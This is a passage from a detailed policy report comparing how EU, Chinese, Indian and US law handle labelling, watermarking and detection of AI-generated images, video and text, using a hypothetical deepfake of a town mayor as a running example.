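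A shared watermark would also reduce false positives. If a platform ran thirteen separate detectors, each with a 0.1% false positive rate, up to 1.3% of unmarked images would trigger at least one of them.

People trying to remove a watermark can use a public detector to check whether they have succeeded. Google limits users to around ten checks a day for this reason, according to Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website*. That limit is high enough for a curious voter but not for a platform, which would need a separate arrangement.

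### Files without marks

A missing mark does not show that a file is genuine. Suppose the 1,000 fakes appear among 10,000 posts, and the other 9,000 are real and carry no AI mark. Since 420 fakes still have marks, a perfect detector would find no mark on 9,580 posts. Of these, 580 are fake, or about 6%, compared with 10% of all posts.

Checking for a mark barely helps identify deceptive fakes. Deceivers made 200 of the 10,000 posts (2%) and 190 of the 9,580 posts without a mark (also about 2%).

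The opposite mistake is to distrust real footage because it has no signed record from a camera. Most cameras and phones in use don't create one. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned footage as signed recordings become common, and they worry about people who document atrocities without access to equipment that signs recordings.

### Real footage with an AI label

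In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Google's public detector classified five apparently genuine photographs from politicians' accounts as "made or edited" with Google AI. One showed supporters in a car park and another an MP on a tram. The politicians or their teams denied using AI, although Full Fact could not rule out small automatic edits. Full Fact chose these images because an earlier version of the tool had flagged them, so they don't show how common the error is.

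Google replied that people who check images without prior suspicion are more likely to get false positives. That is correct, as the example of the million photographs shows, but a platform that scans every upload is also checking images without prior suspicion. On 15 October Google updated the tool, which now returns "Unsure" for all five. Full Fact then found another apparently genuine photograph, from a Sinn Féin MP, that the updated tool still attributed to Google AI.

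General detectors also mislabel real photographs as AI-generated. NewsGuard (2026) tested five of them on 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran. ScamAI labeled six of the photographs AI-generated, ZeroGPT labeled three, and AI or Not labeled one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. The sample is too small to rank the tools precisely, but the errors matter because a newspaper whose real photograph of an air strike is falsely labeled has to defend its reporting while the news is still breaking.

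A label that is technically correct can also create a false impression. Suppose the mayor really does take a bribe and someone films it. An ally of the mayor then uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of wall in one frame and posts the result. The tool adds an accurate mark recording the edit. If the platform's label reduces this to "AI-made", the mayor can dismiss the evidence as a deepfake. Young and colleagues call such tactics reversal attacks.

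Their remedy is to show which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original, so viewers can see that the edit affected only the wall. They accept that this much detail may not fit in a social media feed, and suggest that platforms let users download the full manifest or open it in another tool.

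## EU law: marking by providers, disclosure by deployers

The EU's AI Act regulates fabrications both when they are generated and when they are shown to people. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people when they are showing them a deepfake. Neither duty depends on why anyone wanted the fabrication, so the provider of a video generator has to mark the mayor clip whether the satirist or the rival requested it.

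The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, give the most detailed explanation of both duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The two duties

Article 50(2) covers systems that generate or alter images, video, sound or text. Providers have to mark the output of these systems and offer a way to detect the marks. Marks and detectors have to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks as well as to ordinary edits.

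Standard editing is exempt, including colour correction and removing dust spots. This helps with the problem of real footage carrying an AI label. If the mayor's ally uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of wall in a genuine recording, the tool's provider probably doesn't have to mark the result, but it would have to if the ally replaced the face of the person who hands over the money.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose a deepfake in a way people can see or hear without special tools, no later than when they first encounter it. The provider's mark doesn't meet this requirement, because viewers would need software to find it. The only full exemption for deepfakes is for uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

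Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission considers fact-checking the minimum for such a review, so a campaign that knowingly published an invented article about the mayor would struggle to use the exception.

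Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes made before 2 August, whereas text is exempt only if they had also published it by then. A campaign that generated the mayor clip in July and posts it in December therefore doesn't have to label it, but an unreviewed AI article generated and posted at the same times would need a label. This difference is odd because the rule is meant to inform the audience, who see both for the first time in December.

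Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a production company with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The AI Office would therefore deal with a missing watermark in ChatGPT's images, while a national authority would deal with a missing label on a campaign's video. Anyone, including the mayor, can complain if they have grounds to suspect a violation.

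### What the code of practice adds

The Act does not specify how to mark or label content. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both found the code adequate, so signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the law. Other companies have to prove that their own methods are good enough.

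Signatories that make generators must mark images, audio and video in at least two ways, with signed, time-stamped metadata and with an invisible watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues require both because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. A provider may later switch to one technique if it can prove that this works at least as well. Fingerprints and logs are optional, and the code creates no general duty to keep users' prompts.

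Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough for it, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs no mark at all. The comments that fifty shocked residents might leave on the mayor clip would probably each be shorter than that, so an influence operation could generate all of them unmarked.

Providers must offer detection for free, although one with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get unlimited free access, which goes further than Google's public tool, where daily checks are limited. Indicator counted missing public detectors in August, but these weren't necessarily breaches of the Act, because older systems were still in their grace period.

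By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors interoperable, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains. They can use a common access method that sends each query to the right detector, add a readable signpost to each file that identifies the detector, share one detector, or use a comparable method. With any of these, a voter would not have to guess which company made the mayor clip. An earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark in every image, video and recording, but in the final code this is one of several options.

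Deployers who sign have to use a label built around the capital letters "AI". The EU offers three free icons: one for AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one to which deployers can add information. In user tests in several member states, icons that included a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice. Deployers have to show the label at the beginning of a video and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that it appears in screenshots and short extracts. An audio deepfake normally has to start with a spoken disclaimer.

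The label shows where content came from, not whether it is true. Bontcheva and colleagues state that it isn't meant to inform people about trustworthiness. A campaign could therefore put "AI generated" in the corner of the mayor clip, caption it "The truth about our mayor", and still comply with Article 50, although it might lose a defamation case.

### Drills and decoys

When a company shows a deepfake only to its own staff, the code allows the notice to appear outside the video, for instance on the screen that introduces a training course, but employees must see the notice before they see the deepfake. A security drill with a fake video call from the chief executive can't meet that condition without losing the surprise. The Commission's own examples of deepfakes include a synthetic chief executive congratulating employees, so a synthetic one asking for a bank transfer would presumably count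 too. It is unclear whether a company could meet the condition by warning staff in January that some calls that year will be fake.

Decoy documents have a different problem, because the marking duty applies to the tool that generates them. A fake contract in a file format that supports metadata would carry signed metadata, and a long one would also be watermarked. Signatories have to forbid users to remove metadata marks except for legitimate purposes such as security audits. A defender might argue that making a decoy is a legitimate purpose. Providers may restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts while the technology is unreliable, which would keep most intruders from using them.

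### Who signed

In September, the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories had 95 organisations for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section. The providers included Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI, TikTok and the maker of Grok were missing. Some of them may have signed since, and Article 50 applies even to those that haven't. Companies that haven't signed may still mark their output. ElevenLabs, for example, has agreed to adopt Google's watermark.

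The deployers' list includes Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, several news sites and many small marketing firms, but no recognisable political party. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed only as providers. Meta's signature therefore covers images from its own generator, but would not have required it to label the fake video of the Scottish councillor that a user posted on Facebook.

Google and Meta, two of the largest signatories, have reservations. Google announced its signature on 24 July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), which presents the code as continuing the company's work on watermarks and Content Credentials. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google also warned about added regulatory complexity, and that Meta warned of a growing array of labels "overwhelming people". Meta's concern is more about visible labels than about watermarks, which most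 viewers never notice.

### Why intent does not decide what counts as a deepfake

Under the Act, AI-made content is a deepfake only if it resembles something "existing", such as a person or an event, and could be mistaken for genuine or true. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic clip of an invented mayor would count, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

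Whether content appears authentic is an objective question that doesn't depend on whether the deployer intended to deceive anyone. A satirist who expected everyone to laugh may still have made a deepfake. The answer depends on the content, the setting and the audience that the deployer could reasonably foresee. If that audience includes children or older people with little experience of AI, a clip that would fool them may count as a deepfake for that reason alone.

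The setting can also help the satirist. If the foreseeable audience doesn't expect a true account, even a realistic fabrication may not count as a deepfake, and then Article 50(4) requires no disclosure. Deployers don't have to consider people outside that audience who might see the clip because somebody else shared it. For example, a comedy club that shows the mayor clip to subscribers needn't assume that the whole town will see it.

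### The satire rule

Some satire is realistic enough to be a deepfake, and deployers still have to disclose it. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work, they may do so in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work, which gives satirists more freedom over where to put the label.

The European Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour. It also requires that people who see the work be able to recognise it as satire. Relevant evidence includes exaggeration or irony, the place where the work appears, and what audiences expect there. The EU thus considers the maker's intent, the cues in the work and the audience's understanding, which are all three kinds of evidence that a platform or court might use.

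| Question | What decides it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a deepfake? | Whether it would falsely seem authentic or truthful to part of the foreseeable audience | If not, no disclosure |
| Is it satire? | Whether its maker meant to criticise through humour | If not, the ordinary label, unless it is another kind of creative work |
| Is the satire evident? | Whether the audience can recognise it | If so, flexible placement; if not, the ordinary label |

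The first and third tests are in tension because the clip has to be convincing enough to mislead somebody, yet its satirical nature has to be evident to the people who see it. It can pass both, for example if viewers recognise a sketch as satire but think that the mayor agreed to appear in it. But if most viewers get the joke and a few believe the confession, the satire isn't evident to everyone. The Commission excludes content that is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience", but doesn't say how many confused viewers would be too many.

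The lighter rule therefore gives little help to deadpan satire or to satire mixed with information. Someone who parodies a leaked phone recording, with no sign of a joke until the last second, may have the intention that the definition describes and still need the ordinary label. When a deepfake is both informative and creative, the European Commission wants its informative character to prevail, so comedians who explain real news between jokes could also need the ordinary label.

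This arrangement makes enforcement easier because an authority can often avoid asking about intent. If the satire isn't evident, the ordinary label applies whether the maker was a comedian or the rival's helper. If it is evident, the intention to criticise will rarely be in dispute, and a joke that criticises nobody may still qualify as creative or fictional. But the deployer has to make the first assessment, and a small comedy team without a lawyer may choose the ordinary label to be safe.

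The two labels differ mostly in placement. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires an ordinary label to be embedded in the content or to look as if it were. The label for evident satire can appear beside the video, in the accompanying description, in the credits or even on a cinema ticket. Viewers must still be able to notice it without clicking, which rules out the labels that fact-checkers in Hungary found at the end of long captions. Allowing disclosure in the end credits fits poorly with the code's requirement to disclose no later than the first exposure, because viewers have already seen the deepfake by the time the credits run.

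A label beside the video also stays behind, as a caption does, when somebody downloads the sketch and reposts it. The lighter rule protects the joke but leaves the copy, which is more likely than the original to deceive people, without a visible label.

### Private people who post deepfakes

Article 50(4) applies only to deployers, and the Act excludes people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* interpreted this exclusion narrowly. Under the draft, someone who made a deepfake of their town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it publicly on social media would have had to label it, because a public post that may affect debate on matters of public interest was not purely personal. Criminal activity did not qualify for the exclusion either.

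The final version contains neither restriction. The European Commission's examples of excluded use now include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The exclusion therefore covers the post that the draft used to show the exclusion's limits.

There is a practical case for the final version. The narrower reading would have made authorities that normally supervise products responsible for the posts of millions of people, with fines designed for companies. It would also have done little about anonymous liars, who would ignore the duty. But many private users are honest and would probably have labelled their posts if the law had required it. A complaint about an unlabelled post would also have been simpler than a defamation case, because nobody would have had to prove that the confession was false or damaged the mayor's reputation.

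The Court of Justice could still prefer the draft's reading. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a similar exemption for personal activities in data protection law did not cover publishing people's personal data online for anyone to see. If it applied that reasoning to the AI Act, private people who publicly post deepfakes would have to label them.

The exemption already has limits. Someone who regularly earns money from posting is acting professionally, so an influencer with advertising income has to label deepfakes. A campaign also has to label a deepfake that a volunteer makes on its behalf. If the rival's campaign asks a supporter to generate the mayor clip and post it from a personal account, the campaign is responsible for the label. But an authority would need evidence of the request, because the post itself looks the same as one the supporter thought of alone.

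The provider's duty still applies when a private person uses the tool. The mayor clip should therefore carry a machine-readable mark even if nobody has to label it, and a platform could use that mark to inform viewers.

### What the law asks of platforms

Platforms that only host or transmit other people's content are not deployers, because they have no authority over the use of the AI system. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to. A platform with its own built-in generator may be a provider, in which case it must mark the generator's output. A platform that uses AI for its own advertising is a deployer.

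The Digital Services Act places further duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Article 35(1)(k) lists labelling as a possible measure. A platform would use "prominent markings" to distinguish deepfakes on its service and give users an easy way to indicate that something is a deepfake.

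This covers more content than the AI Act, because it applies to convincing fakes made with any tool. It would include an impressionist's fake recording of the mayor, as Fisher and colleagues would want. But the Commission describes the listed measures as ones that platforms "may adopt", so a platform that leaves a deepfake unlabelled doesn't automatically break the law. To fine a platform over missing labels, the Commission would have to show that the platform's measures against a systemic risk were inadequate overall. One fake confession in a small town is unlikely to be a systemic risk, even if it decides the town's election.

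The Commission has used these powers on AI content. In March 2024 it formally asked eight large platforms and search engines how they dealt with the risks of generative AI, including viral deepfakes. Its open case about Grok is based on the same duties but concerns sexual images rather than missing labels.

An invented example shows how much depends on this weaker duty. Suppose 1,000 deepfakes appear on a platform, and 200 of them were made by organisations or by people who earn money from posting. If all of these deployers obey Article 50(4), those 200 have a visible label. The other 800 come from private users who add no labels, so viewers depend on marks and on the platform to display them. As in the earlier example, suppose 60% of the tools used add marks, 70% of the marks survive, and the platform displays 50% of those.

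| What changes | Private users' deepfakes labelled | Total labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 168 | 368 |
| Every tool adds marks | 800 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 280 | 480 |
| The platform displays every surviving mark | 800 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 = 336 | 536 |
| Both | 800 × 1 × 0.7 × 1 = 560 | 760 |

The AI Act aims at the second row. Even perfect compliance by providers would not get viewers to the fourth row unless the platform also acted, which the Act only encourages.

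### The mayor clip from four publishers

Suppose somebody generates the realistic mayor clip with a hosted tool in December 2026 and shows it to people in the EU. The tool's provider has to mark it in every case, but the duty to inform viewers depends on who publishes it:

| Publisher | Deployer? | What viewers should see |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's campaign | Yes | An "AI" label in the clip |
| A satirical programme | Yes | An "AI" label, which can be outside the picture if the satire is evident |
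| A private citizen | No, according to the final guidelines | No label under the AI Act |
| A platform that carries somebody else's clip | No | No label under the AI Act, but perhaps one under the Digital Services Act if the platform is very large |

The campaign has to disclose that the clip is AI-made even if it believes that the mayor really took a bribe, because the staged confession would still falsely appear authentic. If it hires an advertising agency to make the clip and leaves the use of AI entirely to the agency, the agency becomes the deployer instead. For the clip to count as satire, it would have to be obvious to voters that it was a joke, and a plain confession in the mayor's office contains nothing that would tell them.

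The satirical programme is more likely to qualify for the lighter rule. If a show that opens with a sketch every week has the mayor confess to accepting 400 garden gnomes, both the exaggeration and the setting point to satire. The broadcaster could then put the label beside the video online or in the opening credits on television. If it later posts ten plausible seconds of the sketch on social media, the extract may omit the gnomes and the studio audience. The satire may then no longer be evident, so the broadcaster should put an ordinary label in the picture.

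Article 50 does not require the private citizen to disclose anything, whether the clip is a joke or an attempt to swing the election. An amateur can thus post a deceptive clip without the label that a professional satirist must put on even an obvious sketch. The mayor can still sue for defamation or report the clip to the platform. If the citizen's account starts to earn regular advertising income, the citizen becomes a deployer, even if the clips stay the same.

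The platform may receive all three versions. If it is a small local forum, EU law encourages it to preserve the campaign's label and the provider's mark, but does not require it to show viewers anything. A very large platform might have to label the citizen's clip as part of its measures to protect elections, most plausibly if many such clips were spreading before a vote. If the mayor reports the clip as illegal, either platform has to process the complaint. The European Commission says the platform should disregard any AI label when deciding the complaint, because a label does not make a defamatory video lawful.

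## Chinese law: duties for generators, platforms and users

Unlike the EU's AI Act, Chinese law puts labelling duties on private users and platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with three other agencies in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. They consist of 14 short articles, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and sets technical details such as the size of the lettering.

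A 2019 rule already required "prominent" labels on some AI-made recordings but did not define the term, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026).

### Labels at generation

Under Article 4, providers must put a visible label on output that could confuse the public. *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* (Bond, 2025) lists the covered services, which include chatbots, synthetic voices, face swaps and realistic virtual scenes. The standard adds image, music and video generators whose output could mislead people. The mayor clip would need a label on its opening frame and around the player. If the provider lets the user download the clip, the file must contain the label, so anyone who reposts the file also reposts the label unless they crop or cover it.

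The lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels needs letters at least 50 pixels high. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI", which is a short and a long beep followed by two short ones. The beeps interrupt a recording less than a spoken notice would, but they inform only listeners who know what they mean.

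Article 5 applies to everything a provider generates, whether or not it could confuse anyone. The provider must add metadata that identifies the content as AI-made, names the provider and gives the item a reference number. Watermarks are optional. Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's technology bureau, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that watermarks are robust, but many smaller websites and platforms lack the technical skill to use them. The EU's code of practice requires both metadata and watermarks.

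A company that builds a product on another firm's model is itself a provider. Many companies believed otherwise, according to *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, a report in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报 that summarises inspections China's police cyber bureau described in December 2026.

### How users can obtain an unlabelled copy

Article 9 lets a user ask for output without a visible label. A provider that agrees has to do three things:

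1. It makes clear in its user agreement that the user must label the content and is responsible for how they use it.
2. It leaves the metadata in the file and omits only the visible label.
3. It keeps logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

The regulator's explanation, translated in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, adds that users must declare and label the content before they publish it. The duty to inform viewers therefore moves from the provider to the publisher, while the provider keeps a record of who that publisher might be.

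Article 9 doesn't require the provider to ask why a user wants the clip, so the satirist, the trainer and the rival's helper could all get an unlabelled mayor clip by accepting the same labelling duty. Unlike a claim to be making satire, this promise can have consequences if broken. If the clip appears online without a label, investigators can use the reference number in its metadata to ask the provider who received it. They can then pursue that person for failing to label it, without having to prove an intention to deceive.

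This trace is easy to lose. Someone who records the screen gets a copy without the reference number, and the logs may be gone by the time a clip made in January is posted in August. People who crop the label out of the labelled version never make an Article 9 request. OCPL found paid removal services on the shopping site Taobao and free tools on GitHub, although Article 10 bans both malicious removal and tools that help with it.

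Article 9 suits security drills better than the EU's disclosure duty does. Under Chinese law, a user's duty arises when they publish through an online platform, so a trainer who shows employees a fake video call from their chief executive apparently doesn't have to label it. Decoy documents benefit less because their metadata still identifies them as AI-made.

Honest users give up some privacy in return, because the provider records that they wanted a realistic fabrication without a label. They may also have to pay. OCPL reports that Dreamina, ByteDance's image and video generator, labels free users' output and sells unlabelled output to subscribers. Another ByteDance service for making short dramas explains the legal duty to users who choose unlabelled output. The company's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no visible label by default, and people in China can reach it through a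 VPN.

In December, 联合早报 reports, the police recommended that providers also verify the purpose of sensitive content. Article 9 can be applied without knowing that purpose.

### What platforms must tell viewers

Article 6 requires platforms to check the metadata of uploads, and the wording of the notice depends on the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-made | The content is AI-made |
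| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-made |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-made |

An ally of the mayor could post a genuine recording of a bribe and declare it AI-made to discredit it. Few people would make such a false declaration, but the "may be" in the second notice at least leaves viewers some reason to keep an open mind when someone does.

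In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata. To save costs, the file only has to keep the most recent platform's details. If the mayor clip moves from the video app Douyin to Weibo and then to Bilibili, its metadata need not show that it started on Douyin, so the person who posted it first may be harder to find.

According to Yu, platforms do not have to search for AI content that has neither metadata nor a declaration, because the regulator took into account what they can recognise. On this reading, the third row of the table applies only if a platform happens to find traces, and a platform that looks less carefully has fewer notices to add. OCPL reads the same article as a duty to detect actively. Yu's reading carries more weight because it is the regulator's own, but later campaigns have pushed platforms towards detection anyway.

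The large platforms run detectors. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, described its methods on the first anniversary of the rules (抖音, 2026). It prompts users to declare AI content when the metadata suggests it, uses a set of detection models, lets viewers report missing labels, and checks older posts. Some platforms have commercial reasons to do more than the law requires. Rednote (Xiaohongshu) wants its users to meet other people rather than bots, and OCPL reports that the company acted against more than 800,000 AI-run accounts between January and April 2026.

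More detection also produces more false accusations. Digital artists on Chinese platforms have livestreamed themselves drawing to prove their work is human, according to OCPL. IT之家's *原创内容被判定“AI 生成未标识”，用户把平台告上法庭* reports that a platform decided a user's written answer was unlabelled AI text, hid it and barred the user from posting for a day. The user said the text was original and sued. The platform refused to explain its decision, citing trade secrets.

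The Beijing Internet Court ruled for the user. It accepted that the platform could check for AI content, but held that because the platform controlled the algorithm, it had to reasonably explain the result. The judge noted that someone who writes a quick answer online can hardly be expected to produce drafts. The platform had to restore the text and delete the violation from its records. The ruling sensibly limits the third row of the table, because a notice that text may be AI-generated does much less damage than a penalty based on that suspicion.

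App stores have a smaller role. Under Article 7, they must ask developers whether an app generates AI content and, if so, check its labelling materials. This can keep a non-compliant app out of a store, but it doesn't cover websites, or models that people download and run at home.

### Private users and satirists

Article 10 requires anyone who publishes AI-made content through an online platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function, with no exemption for personal use. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI video of a new Maybach as a joke in August 2025, a month before the rules took effect. Friends congratulated him, and some asked for loans. Wang would now have to declare the video, but a private person who posted it in the EU would not have to under the European Commission's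 guidelines.

Since May 2026, people have also had to choose one of six labels before a platform will publish their short videos. Global Times' *China rolls out short-video labeling rules to boost industry devt* lists them: fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "No labeling needed". The "fictional" label applies to staged scenes however people made them, which partly meets Fisher and colleagues' objection that rules should not treat AI fakes more harshly than other fakes. A dishonest user can still choose "No labeling needed". 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) reports that when state television reporters tried to post videos on 12 platforms, ten required a label, but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao did not.

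The labelling measures contain no exception for satire. An obvious cartoon may not need the provider's visible label because it confuses nobody, but the person who posts it still has to declare it. This need not spoil the joke, because a satirist can use Article 9 to get a clip without the visible label and then use the platform's labelling function to put the notice beside it. EU law allows similar placement for evident satire, but under the Chinese measures the satirist doesn't have to show that the satire is evident.

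More importantly, labelling satire doesn't make it lawful. The same is true in Europe, but China restricts much more political humour. In 2023 the Beijing authorities imposed penalties of about 14.7 million yuan on a comedy company after one of its performers used an army slogan in a joke.

The broadcasting regulator has a separate campaign against AI-altered versions of classic television dramas, historical and revolutionary stories, and films about heroes. Platforms had removed nearly 29,000 such videos by the end of March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). 李's *持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条* (2026) reports almost 9,400 more removals in November. 联合早报's *中国广电总局：严禁AI魔改 用AI须添加内容标识* (2026) reports that in September the regulator told programme makers to label AI content and strictly forbade these alterations. A correctly labelled AI parody of a revolutionary film can therefore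 still break the rules.

A political satirist in China who declares a clip AI-generated may draw attention to it without protecting it, and the Article 9 log links the clip to an account. That log helps investigators find the rival's helper, but it would also help an official find someone who had mocked them. The published figures don't show how often this happens. The internet regulator included vulgar spoofs when it described cases of AI imitation of public figures in November, but the examples in IT之家's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026) are mostly fake endorsements, false rumours of illness and attempts to gain followers.

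### The official figures

Yu's February 2026 article gives totals for roughly the first four months of the rules. Major generators, including Doubao and DeepSeek, labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied users with more than 1 billion files containing labels. Major platforms, including Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu and Weibo, added notices to more than 220 million pieces.

These figures can't give a labelling rate, which needs the number of AI-made posts on the platforms as its denominator. Dividing 220 million by 150 billion gives about 0.15%, but the 150 billion includes text, much of which was probably chatbot answers that nobody posted. Dividing by the 1 billion files gives 22%, which looks more plausible but is no better, because people never posted some of those files and may have posted others many times. Some of the 220 million posts also came from other tools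 or were human work that a platform wrongly suspected of being AI-made.

The share of AI-made posts that the platforms labelled depends heavily on the missing number. If every notice was correct, they labelled 88% if they received 250 million such posts in that time, or 11% if they received 2 billion. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, but that figure covers the whole year, leaves out images and text, and includes clips that nobody posted.

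Yu also cites a survey from a month after the rules took effect, in which 76.4% of internet users said they had clearly noticed more labels and 60% considered them an effective warning. This suggests that many people see the labels, but respondents could not report AI content they had failed to recognise. In June 2026, OCPL still found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote. These were informal searches rather than a sample, so they show that some AI videos are unlabelled but not what share. Douyin's anniversary account gives no labelling rate either.

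### Penalties

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the relevant authorities under other laws.

The first prominent penalties against generators came on 28 April 2026. The regulator found that three ByteDance services had not labelled AI content effectively: Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), the character-chat app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng (Dreamina's Chinese name). The regulator summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details of the penalties, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether the penalties would deter a company of ByteDance's size, or whether Jimeng's sale of unlabelled output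 was part of the problem.

Later actions fell more heavily on people who post. *短视频内容标注不规范？* (崔, 2026) reports that in nearly two months of enforcing the short-video labels, platforms removed 241,000 videos, penalised 21,000 accounts, and added or corrected labels 1.275 million times. The regulator's examples were staged scenes that their makers had not labelled as fiction, such as a single father delivering meals with a child in tow. The regulator closed some of the accounts and barred others from posting.

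People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day by OCPL's count, so platforms made roughly one correction for every 6,000 uploads. That rate could mean that most labels were right or that platforms checked few videos.

A broader campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items by September and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Those totals include violent and sexual content, so they are weak evidence about labelling. In the campaign against imitation of public figures, the regulator removed another 47,000 items and penalised 3,961 accounts.

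The most severe penalties are for false content rather than missing labels. Police handled more than 170 cases of AI-made rumours in the first half of 2026 and punished more than 190 people, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026). They took criminal measures against one person who had posted an AI video of a glass bridge collapsing at a tourist site in Zhangjiajie. Another person, who had invented a norovirus outbreak, received an administrative penalty. These cases fit the argument for acting at publication, because police punished people for what they told the public. But that approach depends heavily on who decides what is false, since police could use the same powers to punish someone for an accurate rumour that embarrasses an official.

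### India's 2026 rules

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 and divided duties similarly. Companies that offer generators must label and mark their output. Social media services with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask people, before they post, to declare whether their content is synthetic. They must also take reasonable technical steps to check the declaration, and label the content if either shows that it is synthetic. This goes further than Yu's reading of Chinese law, since an Indian platform can't simply accept a user's denial. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, which gives it a strong reason to label or remove doubtful content, especially as the same amendments cut the time for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

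### EU and Chinese duties compared

| Actor | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Machine-readable marks on output and a way to detect them; no visible label | Metadata on all output; a visible label if the output could confuse people, unless the user takes over that duty |
| Professional publisher | Visible label on deepfakes and some text; flexible placement for evident satire | Declaration and label for all AI-made content posted online; no satire exception |
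| Private user | No duty under Article 50 | Same duty as a professional publisher |
| Platform | No labelling duty under the AI Act; very large platforms must reduce systemic risks, possibly with labels | Check metadata, add one of three notices, and give users a way to declare AI content |

In the example of 1,000 deepfakes on a European platform, professional publishers posted 200 and labelled all of them, private users posted 800, and viewers saw 368 labels in total. The Chinese duties could increase that total. Suppose private users declare half of their deepfakes, which adds 400 labels to the professionals' 200. The platform has to read and display any marks on the other 400. If 60% of those came from tools that add marks and 70% of the marks survive, the platform labels another 168, for a total of 768.

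But metadata is more fragile than a watermark. If only 40% of the marks survive, the platform finds 96 of the remaining deepfakes instead of 168, and the total falls to 696. Most of the gain over the European figure still comes from the 400 users who declare what they made, and the rival's helper is unlikely to be among them.

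## US law: limits on punishing publication and on making platforms act

An American state that copied the labelling duties of the EU or China would probably have to defend them in court. Satirists, a political committee and the platform X have challenged state laws on political deepfakes under the First Amendment, Section 230 or both. Their cases test the fourth premise, that lawmakers can lawfully impose duties at publication. This premise is hardest to satisfy in the United States.

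| State law | Who has the duty | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | People who distribute deceptive election media | Unconstitutional (August 2025); the order protects only the plaintiffs |
| California, AB 2655 | Large platforms | Invalid under Section 230 (August 2025); California appealed |
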